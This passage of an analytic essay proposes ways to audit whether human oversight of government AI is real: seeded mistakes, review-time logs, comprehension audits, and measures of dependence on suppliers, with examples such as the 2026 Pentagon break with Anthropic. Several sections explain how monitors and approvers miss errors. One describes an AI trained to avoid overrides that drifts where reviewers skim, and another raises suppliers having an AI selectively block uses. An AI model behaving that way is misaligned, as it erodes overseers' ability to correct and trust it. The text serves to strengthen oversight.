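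*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) provides the most careful measurement of how good overrides are. It studies bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city who receive an algorithm's recommendation to release or detain each defendant. By law, the judges may consider only the risk of misconduct, which means missing court or being arrested again after release.

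Angelova and colleagues compare each judge with what the algorithm would have achieved at the same release rate, because a lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply by releasing more people. Nobody knows what a detained defendant would have done if released, but the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges should see similar defendants. The results for defendants whom only the lenient judges released therefore help to show what the strict judges' detained defendants would have done.

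In the study, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had picked their overrides at random. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%.

The good and bad judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates, at similar risk levels and for similar-looking defendants, so a court administrator could learn almost nothing from override rates about which judges to trust. The judges seem to have differed in how they used information the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on factors such as mental health, drug use and money, while the worse ones put more on demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had been arrested for a serious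 violent offence while on release.

These results count against treating frequent overrides as proof of sound oversight, but they are also evidence against AI rule. A judge who overrides an algorithm at random still determines who goes to jail, so the algorithm isn't ruling that courtroom. The override rate is at least loosely related to how much authority humans have, which is separate from how well they use it.

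Angelova and colleagues say the city could substantially reduce misconduct by automating release decisions, and their figures seem to support this. But automation would also move real authority from the judges to the algorithm, or to whoever sets its threshold. Officials will be able to make the same argument for automation in any office where the AI outperforms most of the people checking it, and current systems are far more capable than a bail score. The city could instead keep the 10% of judges who improve on the algorithm, but it would first have to identify them.

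The bail study also suggests a better measure of influence than the override rate. Release rates in the city fall sharply at the score where the recommendation switches from release to detain. Defendants just on either side of that cutoff are nearly identical, so any sudden difference in their treatment comes from the recommendation. If judges released 80% of defendants just below the cutoff and 50% just above it, the recommendation would determine the outcome in about 30% of borderline cases. An agency whose AI turns scores into recommendations could calculate this from ordinary records, but the result applies only to cases near the cutoff.

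The Spanish and American tools all made forecasts about people. According to De-Arteaga and colleagues, research on such tasks has mostly found algorithm aversion, a tendency to ignore a tool after seeing it err. Research on automation bias, the opposite tendency to follow a tool despite signs that it is wrong, has mostly looked at tasks whose answers people could in principle check, such as diagnosing a fault in a cockpit. Many of the orders a language model might draft for a licensing agency are more like these checkable tasks, so bail judges' override rates may be a poor guide to how often officials would overturn them. In the randomised trial by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin, experts mostly went along with an AI agent's arbitrary lean, which also suggests that deference could be the bigger problem with newer systems.

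### When silence means control

Long before AI, political scientists debated what it means that the US Congress rarely overrules the agencies it has set up. In *Bureaucratic Discretion or Congressional Control?* (1983), Weingast and Moran argued that a legislature that hardly ever intervenes may be in full control, because an agency that expects punishment for straying will work out what the legislators want and do it, leaving them nothing to overrule. Many observers had instead taken the lack of intervention as a sign that the agencies did as they liked.

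Weingast and Moran studied the Federal Trade Commission, which Congress attacked at the end of the 1970s for being too aggressive towards business. They thought the agency had been following the relevant congressional subcommittees all along, and got into trouble when the membership changed and the new members wanted something else. The usual account was that Congress had finally caught a runaway agency.

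Critics replied that a lack of intervention is just as consistent with abdication, since legislators who have stopped paying attention don't intervene either. The amount of intervention therefore can't settle the argument, so Weingast and Moran looked at whether the agency's choice of cases moved with the preferences of the legislators overseeing it.

The same test would work for an AI system. Suppose a new minister wants stricter licensing, and an auditor compares the drafts and the overrides before and after the announcement:

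| | Approvers overturn few drafts | Approvers overturn many drafts |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts become stricter | The AI is following the minister | The drafts overshoot, or the approvers resist the new policy |
| Drafts stay the same | Nobody is putting the new policy into effect | People are enforcing the policy by hand |

A low override rate can be reassuring, but it is alarming when a minister's wishes change, the AI's drafts don't, and the approvers keep signing them. Even then, the AI may not be ruling, since the approvers might dislike the minister's policy and welcome drafts that ignore it.

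New ministers don't arrive often, so an auditor might prefer to rerun old files. A copy of the system could process 1,000 past applications under the current policy and again under a stricter one the director has written down. Experienced staff, working separately, might judge that 80 of the outcomes should change. If the AI changes 75 of those and few others, it follows instructions. If it changes only ten, the director's wishes have little effect on the drafts, whatever the override rate. No real applicant is affected, so the auditor can repeat the test every year and try policies nobody intends to adopt.

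The rerun shows only that the system responds to instructions on the day of the test. Weingast and Moran's argument also depends on a credible threat, such as Congress's power to cut an agency's budget or block its appointments. A Polish counsellor who had to justify every change to the ministry was in a much weaker position, and so is a director whose agency has no other way to process its applications. An auditor should therefore check whether past overrides held, or whether the same kind of draft came back the following month.

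An AI system trained to avoid overrides learns what the approver will let through, which isn't always what the approver wants. Suppose the director reads refusals closely, because applicants appeal against them, but skims grants. The system will learn to match the director's wishes on refusals, but it will get little correction on grants, and its drafts there could move far from what the director wants without a single override. The overall override rate would be low and falling, just as it would be if the system had learned the director's policy perfectly. An auditor might be able to distinguish these two cases by testing how the system responds to new instructions, separately for refusals and grants.

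## Tests of whether human review is real

Override records don't show how many mistakes approvers miss, but an auditor can find out by planting some mistakes and counting how many the approvers catch.

### Seeded cases

At the licensing agency, one of these seeded cases might be a draft that grants a licence on an expired certificate, and another might refuse an applicant over a conviction that belongs to someone else with the same name. The results hold only for the kinds of mistake in the test, so the planted mistakes should resemble those the AI really makes, which the tester can look for in successful appeals. An agency that planted only wrong postcodes could report a high catch rate but would learn almost nothing about whether its reviewers catch bad licensing decisions.

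The tester builds each case from an old file, changes the facts and the applicant's name, and has the agency's usual AI system write up the wrong decision so that the draft reads like any other. If an approver signs it, the software has to hold the order back, or the test might let an unqualified person start work.

Approvers can know that the agency runs tests, but they shouldn't know which files are tests or when to expect one. Neither should their managers, since a poor result reflects on them, or the company that supplies the AI. Spreading the test files over the whole day helps to hide them and shows whether approvers' attention fades. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue" among people who supervise AI agents: after approving many requests in a row, they stop paying close attention. A daily average would not reveal a drop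 from 80% of test files caught in the morning to 40% by four o'clock.

An approver who fixes the punctuation in a seeded draft and signs it has missed the mistake, and so, arguably, has one who sends it back for an unrelated reason. An approver who rejects every draft will catch every seeded case, so the licensing agency also needs to know how often its approvers overturn drafts that were right. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes how airport security researchers deal with the same problem. They count how often people flag or pass dangerous bags, and how often they flag or pass harmless ones. Once the agency has the override rates for both wrong and right drafts, it can also use the override formula to calculate the AI's error rate. If approvers overturn 2% of all drafts, 11% of the wrong ones and 1% of the right ones, then 10% of the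 drafts must be wrong.

That calculation assumes that seeded mistakes are as hard to spot as real ones. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article on AI in software security, proposes a ratio that an auditor could use to check this. It divides the reviewer's miss rate on the AI's own mistakes by the miss rate on mistakes seeded by someone else. Suppose a second team decides a batch of files afresh and finds that approvers missed 60% of the AI's own mistakes but only 20% of the seeded ones. The ratio is 3, and the agency's 80% catch rate on seeded mistakes far overstates its 40% catch rate on real ones.

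The number of test cases an agency needs depends on what it wants to know, and detecting a complete failure of review takes relatively few. Approvers who catch a share $c$ of mistakes will miss all of $n$ cases seeded with mistakes with probability $(1-c)^n$. With 60 cases and a catch rate of 5%, that probability is 4.6%, so if approvers catch none of the 60, their true catch rate is probably below 5%. This is the statistical rule of three: after $n$ trials without a success, the success rate is below about $3/n$ with 95% confidence.

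Partial success takes more cases to measure. If approvers catch 30 of 60, the true rate could be between about 37% and 63%, and estimating it to within five points either way takes nearly 400 cases. Judging individuals is harder still. Ten approvers with six cases each might have an overall rate of 50% because five catch everything and five catch nothing. But an approver who misses all six could still have a true catch rate of nearly 40%, so the agency would need more cases before retraining anyone.

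### False threats at airports

Many airports already run this kind of test. Software projects a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb onto that of a real passenger's bag and records whether the security screener notices. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) reports that many countries require this method, known as threat image projection. Screeners at the European airport in the study caught 88% of the projected threats, and earlier studies found rates of about 80% to 90%. Under European Union rules, screeners at many airports who fall below a minimum must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

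Real threats are so rare that screeners get almost no feedback from them on how well they are doing. People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. With false threats added, screeners have more to find and learn promptly when they miss one, so the test probably improves the performance it measures. An auditor who wants to know how well an agency reviewed its orders before testing began should therefore give most weight to the first round, which nobody was expecting.

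Screeners can sometimes tell that a threat is false. Riz à Porta and colleagues had 51 screeners rate 600 of the images, and 34% showed either a visible fault, such as a knife passing through the heel of a shoe, or a scenario no attacker would choose, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems affected 65% of threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% of those projected onto bags. The effect on the airport's result can't have been enormous, though. Even if screeners had caught every unrealistic image, an overall rate of 88% would mean they caught about 82% of the rest.

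The airport results show that an organisation can run seeded tests for years as part of normal work, but not that officials would catch 88% of an AI's mistakes. A screener searches the image for a weapon, whereas the director starts from a finished draft that already contains a conclusion. People also agree on what a gun is, while two experienced officials might disagree about whether an applicant is "suitable", so seeded cases work best for mistakes of fact or clear breaches of a written policy.

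### Time per case

An agency can calculate review time from logs it probably already keeps. An approver who signs 400 files in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, with no breaks. At 240 words a minute, that is enough time to read about 290 words. If the typical file is 3,000 words long, the approver can't have read more than about a tenth of it.

Review time can rule out careful review, but it can't prove that careful review happened, because a file may sit open while the approver is away. A short review isn't always inadequate, since airport screeners decide within seconds and still catch most planted threats.

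Average review time also doesn't show how the time was divided among files. The approver might have spent ten seconds on each of 380 of the same 400 files and about 21 minutes on each of the other 20. This could be a sensible way to spend the day, provided that something other than the AI picks the 20, because an AI that picks the files for close review also determines which mistakes a person might find.

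An auditor can test a whole organisation by comparing the time it would take to read everything its AI produces with the time staff have. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read all the output of their AI agents. Staff have responded by building tools to track what the agents are doing.

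In software projects, the number of comments reviewers make per line of code can show whether they are paying less attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined human review of code changes in open-source AI projects between early 2024 and mid-2026. The share of changes with no detectable AI use that got a human review stayed at about 80%. But reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their early level on those changes, and to 36% on changes that did show AI use. Over the same period, the amount of code submitted by the typical regular contributor nearly tripled.

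The figures are consistent with reviewers making about as many comments as before across far more code. Cleaner or wordier code could also attract fewer comments per line, so the drop doesn't prove neglect. But anyone who tracked only whether a person had reviewed each change would have missed the drop.

### A judgment before the AI's answer

Approvers can also record their own decision before they see the AI's. Mitchell and colleagues cite research showing that people are more likely to agree with an AI system if they see its answer before forming their own. Ghanem makes the same point in statistical terms, saying that a reviewer who has already read the AI's answer is no longer independent of it.

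To test whether the approver defers to the AI, the agency could take a random sample of 200 applications and hide the AI's drafts. The approver decides each application, then sees the draft and decides again. Suppose the two disagree at first on 40 applications, and the approver switches to the AI's answer on 30 of them. The approver may have deferred to the AI, or the AI may have been right, so a separate panel would have to judge the 40 files without knowing who had decided what. If the AI was right on 20 and the approver switched on 18 of those, the drafts helped the approver correct 18 mistakes. If the approver also switched on 12 of the 20 where the AI was wrong, the approver gave up a correct decision in 60% of those cases.

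The first round of answers also gives a baseline for judging the AI's influence. Here the approver would have agreed with the AI on 160 of the 200 files without seeing the drafts.

Deciding from scratch takes the time that the AI was supposed to save, so an agency would do it only for a sample of files. Approvers may take more care with those files than usual. The test also requires that approvers still have the skill to decide without the AI.

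### Whether approvers understood what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose "comprehension audits" for companies that use AI to do AI research. An independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as an experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies it without telling the staff responsible. The auditor then calls the staff to a meeting at short notice, so they can't cram. For up to about ninety minutes, the staff explain what the work does, why they designed it that way and how it could fail. They can use AI to find and display material, but not to answer questions.

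No single person in the group has to know everything, as long as at least one member can answer adequately on each important aspect. If nobody can, the group fails, and the company must pause any release that depends on the work until the group has corrected the problem. Individuals face no punishment, but a whole unit can lose its authority to release anything after repeated failures.

The arithmetic is similar to that for seeded cases. If people don't understand a quarter of the work, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they don't understand 5% of it, a 99% chance requires 90 audits. One failure in 17 is reason for the company to look harder, but it isn't enough to show how widespread the problem is.

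The licensing agency could use a much shorter test, in which an auditor picks an order the director signed yesterday and asks the director which document settled it and what change in the facts would have led to a refusal. A director who had signed without reviewing it would struggle to answer, even if the order was correct. Seeded cases can't reveal this lack of review when the order is correct, because they test only whether approvers notice mistakes.

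Bodkin and colleagues argue that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. That seems too strong for a government. A minister's approval of a bridge means something even if the minister doesn't understand the engineering, because an engineer who does understand it answers to the minister. Bodkin and colleagues already allow for this by requiring that the group understand the work collectively. The auditor would need to find out whether anyone in the chain between the AI and the minister could explain the decision.

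No company has yet piloted the audits, and the grading standards are untested. Reviewers might also understand an order completely but have no power to change it. A good result would therefore rule out only ignorance as a way of losing real authority.

### Rules that require a human

Many laws require human oversight of algorithms without requiring any of these tests. In a 2022 paper, *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green examined 41 policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies ask. He also argued that the policies make it easier for governments to adopt faulty or controversial algorithms, because an agency can answer its critics by pointing to the person who checks the output, and both the agency and the supplier can avoid blame when the system does harm.

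*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) calls this danger an illusion of control, which arises when people are responsible for preventing harm but lack the means to do it.

Green's claim about human ability is too pessimistic for some offices. The child protection screeners in Allegheny County noticed, at least some of the time, that a faulty tool was giving them bad scores. But his proposed remedy doesn't depend on people always failing. He wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that its form of human oversight works, before the public reviews the plan and decides whether to allow it. Seeded cases could provide that evidence, though they could also become a new source of false comfort if an agency chose easy cases and advertised the score.

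The most prominent law of this kind is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers "high-risk" systems, including many that governments use. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their tendency to over-rely on it, override it and stop it. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, though exceptions are possible for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

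Article 14 of the EU's AI Act does not yet apply. The EU amended the Act in July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026) and delayed its rules for high-risk systems, which include Article 14 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). According to the law firm VdA, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems and from 2 August 2028 to those built into products.

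Even then, the article sets no minimum catch rate. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) describes two ways to check compliance. An inspector could use a checklist to confirm that staff have had training and a warning about over-reliance, and that there is a stop button. Or researchers could watch staff supervise the system for a set period and see whether they notice bad outputs and override them correctly.

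The director who signs everything without reading it could pass the checklist. Langer and colleagues share this concern, but they point out that experiments are expensive, need specialists and may produce results that don't apply to other offices. Someone would also have to decide how often to repeat them, for instance after each update to the AI. They suggest combining the approaches, using an experiment when the checklist leaves doubt. Seeded cases look like a reasonable compromise, because they test what people do and can be run within the ordinary queue.

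The two-person rule for identifications gives much better protection if each person compares the photographs before seeing the system's match. If both see the match first, they may make the same mistake for the same reason.

### When AI does the reviewing

During 2026 some organisations began to say openly that people couldn't review everything. In October Rudolf Rojas, who manages IT programmes and security at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer had the staff or contract support (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts*). He wanted AI tools to do the work and report back. The year before, more than 15,000 of the department's employees, close to 15%, had accepted an offer to resign (MPR News, 2025).

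Rojas was speaking mainly about IT and network security, and he attached conditions, including minimal privileges for the AI and continuous monitoring. At the same event, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection argued for keeping humans in the loop. The USDA still says on its website that human judgment and oversight are essential to everything it does with AI. Rojas's remark shows how a department can keep its official policy while losing the people needed to carry it out, though it doesn't establish that AI decides farm loans without review. FedScoop reports that the Department of Transportation has also been considering whether workers always need to be in the loop. By contrast, The Regulatory Review's *Challenges of the Chainsaw Approach to Public Sector Automation* argues that mass layoffs make it harder to oversee automated agencies effectively.

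Bodkin and colleagues quote an OpenAI researcher, Daniel Selsam, who wrote that he barely looks at raw code any more, and another who said staff have no real choice but to have one copy of a model read another's output. At Anthropic, automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts (records of what AI systems did) a week and send about 50 of them, or one in 2,000, to people.

The ratio alone doesn't show that the arrangement is bad. If people spent 72 seconds on each of the 100,000 transcripts, the work would take 2,000 hours, or one 40-hour week for 50 people. A large company could afford that, but 50 transcripts that get an hour each may well receive more real review than 100,000 that get a glance. The arrangement's value depends on how the monitors choose the 50. If 500 of the flagged transcripts in a week contained something serious, people would see at most a tenth of those 500, however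 carefully they read.

Reading a random sample of the flagged transcripts that don't reach people would help, but not much if serious problems are rare. Finding no problems in 300 of them would show only that the problem rate is probably below 1%, which still allows for almost 1,000 a week. Planting transcripts with known problems would test the whole chain more efficiently. Suppose the monitors flag 90% of the planted problems and pass half of those on to people, who recognise 90% of what they see. The chain then catches about 40% of the planted problems. Testing only the human readers would give a score of 90%, even though the chain misses about 60%.

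AI reviewers can be very good at finding planted mistakes. Ghanem cites a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, in which AI systems working without human help found 54 of the 63 software flaws the organisers had planted. He worries that an AI reviewer may miss the mistakes that a similar AI makes. If a drafting system gets 10% of files wrong and an independent checker misses 10% of mistakes, 1% of files go out wrong. If the checker shares the drafter's blind spots and misses half of its mistakes, 5% go out wrong, even though the checker catches 90% of the mistakes that a person plants.

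Ghanem thinks that a different kind of model, or conventional software that checks fixed rules, can restore some of this independence. Human reviewers also share blind spots, so adding a person isn't automatically better than adding a different machine. He would have only people decide what the system should do, be accountable for the results, and hold the power to stop it.

When people read only the one transcript in 2,000 that monitors flag, their main contribution to the review is choosing what the monitors look for. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which someone corrects a single output before it does harm, from systemic oversight, in which someone watches the pattern over weeks and redesigns the system. People can keep systemic oversight after giving up most real-time oversight, but an auditor would have to test it differently. The auditor could ask the people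 in charge to tighten one of the monitors' criteria, then plant transcripts that break only the new rule and check whether any reach a human reviewer.

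## Dependence of core services on particular AI systems

The power to stop an AI system is of little use to officials if stopping it would do too much harm. That harm increases with how much their services depend on the system. Dependence here means how much worse a service would be without a particular AI system, given the available substitutes.

### Measuring the loss

An auditor can ask how many essential functions would stop without the system, how long a replacement would take, what switching would cost, and how many services would fail together. For a single agency, everything except the last question fits into one figure:

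$$L=k+\sum_f v_f\,s_f\,t_f$$

Here $v_f$ is the value of one day of function $f$, $s_f$ is the share of that function that would stop, $t_f$ is the number of days until a substitute works, and $k$ is the one-off cost of switching.

Suppose a licensing agency uses one AI system for all ten of its functions, each worth 100,000 dollars a day, and keeps a rival system that could take over in two days. If the first system became unavailable, the agency would lose 2 million dollars, ignoring the one-off cost of switching. A second agency uses AI for only one function of the same value but would need 180 days to replace the system, so it would lose 18 million dollars. Measured by these losses, the second agency is nine times as dependent on its AI system, even though it uses AI for a tenth as many functions.

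Evaluators can easily undercount the functions that would stop without an AI system, because functions depend on each other. If a licensing office uses the system only to check applicants' identities but can't issue a licence without that check, losing the system would stop nearly all of its work. Switching the system off for a day would reveal most of these dependencies but understate the damage from a long outage, since staff who can clear one day's backlog by working late couldn't clear sixty days' worth. The share of functions that would stop also depends on whether staff can still do the work by hand, which needs a separate test.

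Looking at the loss to each agency separately doesn't show how many would fail at once. Suppose ten agencies each lose their AI on 1% of days. If they use separate systems that fail independently, two or more are down together on about 0.4% of days, and all ten are almost never down together. If they share one system, all ten are down together on 1% of days, or three or four days a year. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, but an agency that loses its own separate system can usually borrow staff from the others.

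### Concentration that a list of suppliers hides

Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl index, the sum of the suppliers' squared percentage shares. If ten suppliers each provide 10% of a government's AI services, the index is $10\times10^2=1{,}000$. If one supplier provides them all, it is 10,000.

If seven of the ten suppliers have built their products on the same underlying model, that model supports 70% of the services and three others support 10% each. The index calculated by model is then $70^2+3\times10^2=5{,}200$. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized suppliers that would produce the same score. This number falls from 10 to about 1.9, even though the government still has a contract with each of the ten companies.

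Concentration can also occur further down the supply chain. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, divides the supply chain for generative AI into hardware, computing infrastructure, training data, pre-trained models and the applications that people use. Its report *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) notes that hardware and computing infrastructure are especially concentrated. If all ten AI suppliers rented servers from one cloud company, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of concentration for that layer would be 10,000, the maximum.

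Even software that a government writes itself can depend on an outside company's model. Privacy International's *From Big Oil to Big Algorithm* describes Consult, a tool British officials built in-house on OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the public's responses to government consultations.

Data on concentration are sparse. The best come from surveys of British financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which the FSB summarises. The top three model providers made up 44% of the providers that firms named in 2024, up from 18% in 2022, and the top three cloud companies had about three-quarters of cloud usage. Depending on how the top three divide their share, the 2024 index is between about 650 and 1,900 for models and between about 1,900 and 5,600 for cloud services. The figure for models counts how often firms named a provider, so a model that serves all of a bank's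 customers may count the same as one that a few analysts try out.

A government can have a high concentration index without being highly dependent on its supplier. If it buys everything from one company but could replace that company within a day, its index is 10,000, yet losing the company would do little harm. Variety also protects the government as a whole better than it protects any one agency. If ten agencies each use a different model and one model disappears, the agency that used it still loses all of its AI service.

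### How finance keeps track

Banks and insurers in the European Union already have to keep much of the information this kind of audit would need. The Digital Operational Resilience Act, which has applied since January 2025, requires each firm to keep a register of its contracts with outside technology suppliers. The EBA, the EU's banking authority, has confirmed that this duty applies to every firm the Act covers, including the smallest. According to Leung (2026), firms had until 30 April 2025 to submit their registers.

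According to ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025), the EU's financial supervisors collected the registers and used them to identify suppliers that matter to the whole industry. No single bank could have done this, because each sees only its own contracts. In November 2025 the supervisors designated 19 companies as critical, and they now oversee them directly. PayTechLaw's *European Supervisory Authorities publish list of critical ICT third‑party providers* reports that they considered how easily firms could replace each supplier and how concentrated the market was. It names Google Cloud, Microsoft and Oracle among the 19. Morgan Lewis' *DORA* (2025) describes the companies on the list as cloud, data centre, network and specialist financial technology providers. Those categories don't include AI developers as such, though some of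 the cloud companies also sell AI models.

The Act also tries to prevent concentration by requiring firms to assess, before signing a contract, whether it would add to their reliance on too few suppliers, according to the text reproduced by Springlex (2022). Leung notes that firms need documented and tested exit strategies for critical services. At a licensing agency, an exit plan would specify which system takes over, who has to approve the switch, how the files are moved and how long the process takes. A test would involve moving some real applications to the other system and timing it.

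The Financial Stability Board (FSB) suggests indicators for authorities to monitor, including the share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers, the number of critical services that rely on a single provider, and the estimated cost and time of switching providers. It also suggests counting the major financial institutions whose critical operations rely on outside AI. Most of these indicators would transfer easily to government.

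Few authorities yet collect indicators of dependence on particular AI systems. The Financial Stability Board (FSB) surveyed its members in early 2025 and received 28 responses from 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Fewer than half of the respondents collected monitoring data every year, and none did so more often. The FSB found little evidence of in-depth work on how easily firms could substitute one AI service for another, which is the part of dependence that matters most here. Firms usually judge for themselves which uses are critical, and they disagree about basic labels, such as whether a model they got from someone else and modified is their own or third-party.

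A government could copy the structure of these records, but it would need to add to them:

| Record | What finance collects | What a government would need to add |
|---|---|---|
| Register | Contracts with outside technology suppliers | In-house tools, models downloaded without a contract, and the model and cloud service beneath each tool |
| Exit plan | How a firm would leave the supplier of a critical service | The time a trial switch took, and a plan for many agencies switching at once |
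| FSB's indicators | Reliance on outside AI, concentration, and the cost and time of switching | Who can withdraw or restrict each system, and for which uses |

A backup plan that would work for one agency can fail when many agencies use it at once. If forty agencies all name the same substitute, and the company that sells it can take on five new agencies a month, the last would wait eight months. An independent body would also have to check the government's entries in the register, as supervisors do for banks, because a ministry has little reason to disclose that it can't work without a supplier. The full register would help anyone who wanted to attack the state, so the public might see only totals.

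### The order to stop using Claude

The US government's break with Anthropic in 2026 shows how much leaving an AI system in practice can differ from the exit plan. Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?* reports that at the start of the year, Anthropic's Claude was the only large language model publicly known to be operating on the Pentagon's classified networks. Claude was also part of Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that the military uses for intelligence analysis and targeting.

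Anthropic's contracts barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In January the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, directed the Pentagon to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. He gave Anthropic until 27 February to accept, and it refused the day before, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

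President Trump then ordered agencies to "immediately cease" using Anthropic's technology but gave them six months to phase it out, as Futurism's *Killer Claude* reports. In early March Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk. On 6 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical and within 180 days, by 2 September.

The military kept using Maven, with Claude inside it, in its campaign in Iran and planned to continue until a replacement was available, according to Washington Post sources cited by McNamee. In mid-March, the official in charge of the Pentagon's AI expected to need over a month just to begin moving those operations to another model, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

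Installing a different model takes minutes, but the Pentagon also had to deal with what people had built around the old one. Maven used prompts and workflows built with Claude, as Jeans and Stone reported for Reuters. Each replacement also needed security approval, and a former official quoted by Scientific American said that even installing Microsoft Office at the Pentagon takes months. Users had to retrain too, because they had learned where Claude tended to go wrong. The former official worried that they would keep checking for those mistakes when the new model made different ones.

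The Pentagon's technology chief, Emil Michael, said on 10 September that about 90% of the work had moved off Anthropic and that Maven had switched months earlier. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) also quotes him calling it a mistake to have been "solely reliant on one model". By early October the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's products. It had planned to finish by the end of August but ran late because Claude was built into so many systems, according to *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean news report that draws on the BBC.

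The whole process took about seven months from the president's order. A register that recorded only the time needed to install another model would have understated this by a factor of thousands. Other organizations could take more or less time, since the Pentagon has unusually slow security reviews but also a great deal of money and several AI companies eager for its business. The case also doesn't show what the military would have lost if Claude had suddenly become unavailable, because the Pentagon kept using it until replacements were ready.

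The defence contractor Lockheed Martin expected "minimal impacts" because no part of its work depended on a single model vendor, according to Fortune (2026). This was the company's own forecast, but it fits the Pentagon's experience.

The legal position is split because the government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two different laws. In August a federal judge in California found one designation to be unlawful retaliation (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). The judge blocked the order that all agencies cut ties with Anthropic but left the Pentagon free to stop buying Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, so the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems. Anthropic said it was considering further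 review (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*).

The Pentagon now barely depends on Claude, having replaced it with other companies' models, including OpenAI's and xAI's, but its dependence on AI in general may well have grown. An auditor looking for AI rule should therefore calculate how much of each service would be lost without its present system and how much would be lost without any system of that kind.

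### What an outage can reveal

Outages are accidental tests of dependence. They are shorter than a withdrawal of an AI system, but nobody has time to prepare for them. According to the FSB, *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?* (2024), a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, found that ChatGPT outages were robustly associated with trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices.

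So many investors seem to have been using ChatGPT that its outages were visible in market data. A register of each firm's critical systems could easily have missed this, because a tool that is a convenience for each trader can still matter to the market as a whole. A government could look for the same pattern by comparing how many cases its staff close during an outage with how many they close at other times. If output drops during outages in an office that reports no AI use, staff are probably using it anyway.

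Comparisons of trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times have to allow for other events, because a busy news day could increase both trading and demand for the chatbot, and heavy demand can cause an outage. A service that copes with two hours of downtime may still be unable to cope with two months. A change in trading during an outage shows that people were relying on ChatGPT, but not that anyone was using their reliance to influence what they bought.

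### Why dependence isn't rule

Dependence on an AI system matters to AI rule only if the system, or whoever controls it, can use the threat of withdrawal, or the harm withdrawal would cause, to shape decisions. Societies depend on electricity more heavily than any government depends on AI, and a long blackout would stop hospitals, payments and water supplies. Electricity still doesn't rule them, because it has no policy and can't make its return conditional on a change in the law.

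People who control the supply of electricity can sometimes use a country's dependence on it to put pressure on the government. In early 1974, a dispute with coal miners led the British government to limit most businesses to three days of electricity a week. The prime minister, Edward Heath, called an election on the question of who governed Britain and lost office. The country had been just as dependent on electricity a few years earlier, but in 1974 a group of people could restrict the supply and wanted something in return.

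The earlier formula helps show when a threat would work. An official who cares only about cost will give in if $pL>c$, where $p$ is the chance that the supplier carries out the threat, $L$ is the loss from withdrawal and $c$ is the cost of giving in. Suppose meeting a supplier's demand would cost 5 million dollars. The agency that would lose 18 million should give in if it thinks the chance of withdrawal is above about 28%, while the agency that would lose 2 million should refuse even if withdrawal is certain. A supplier also loses a customer by withdrawing, which makes its threats less believable, especially if rivals are ready to take over.

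An AI supplier can serve a ministry while refusing uses that support a particular policy, which a power company can't easily do. An American official complained in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) that it would be unworkable to negotiate individual uses with Anthropic, or to have Claude unexpectedly block some of them. According to Huamani, the appeals court later accepted that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic would alter Claude to stop it from performing military functions. Selective refusal harms the supplier less than complete withdrawal and puts pressure on the specific decision the supplier opposes.

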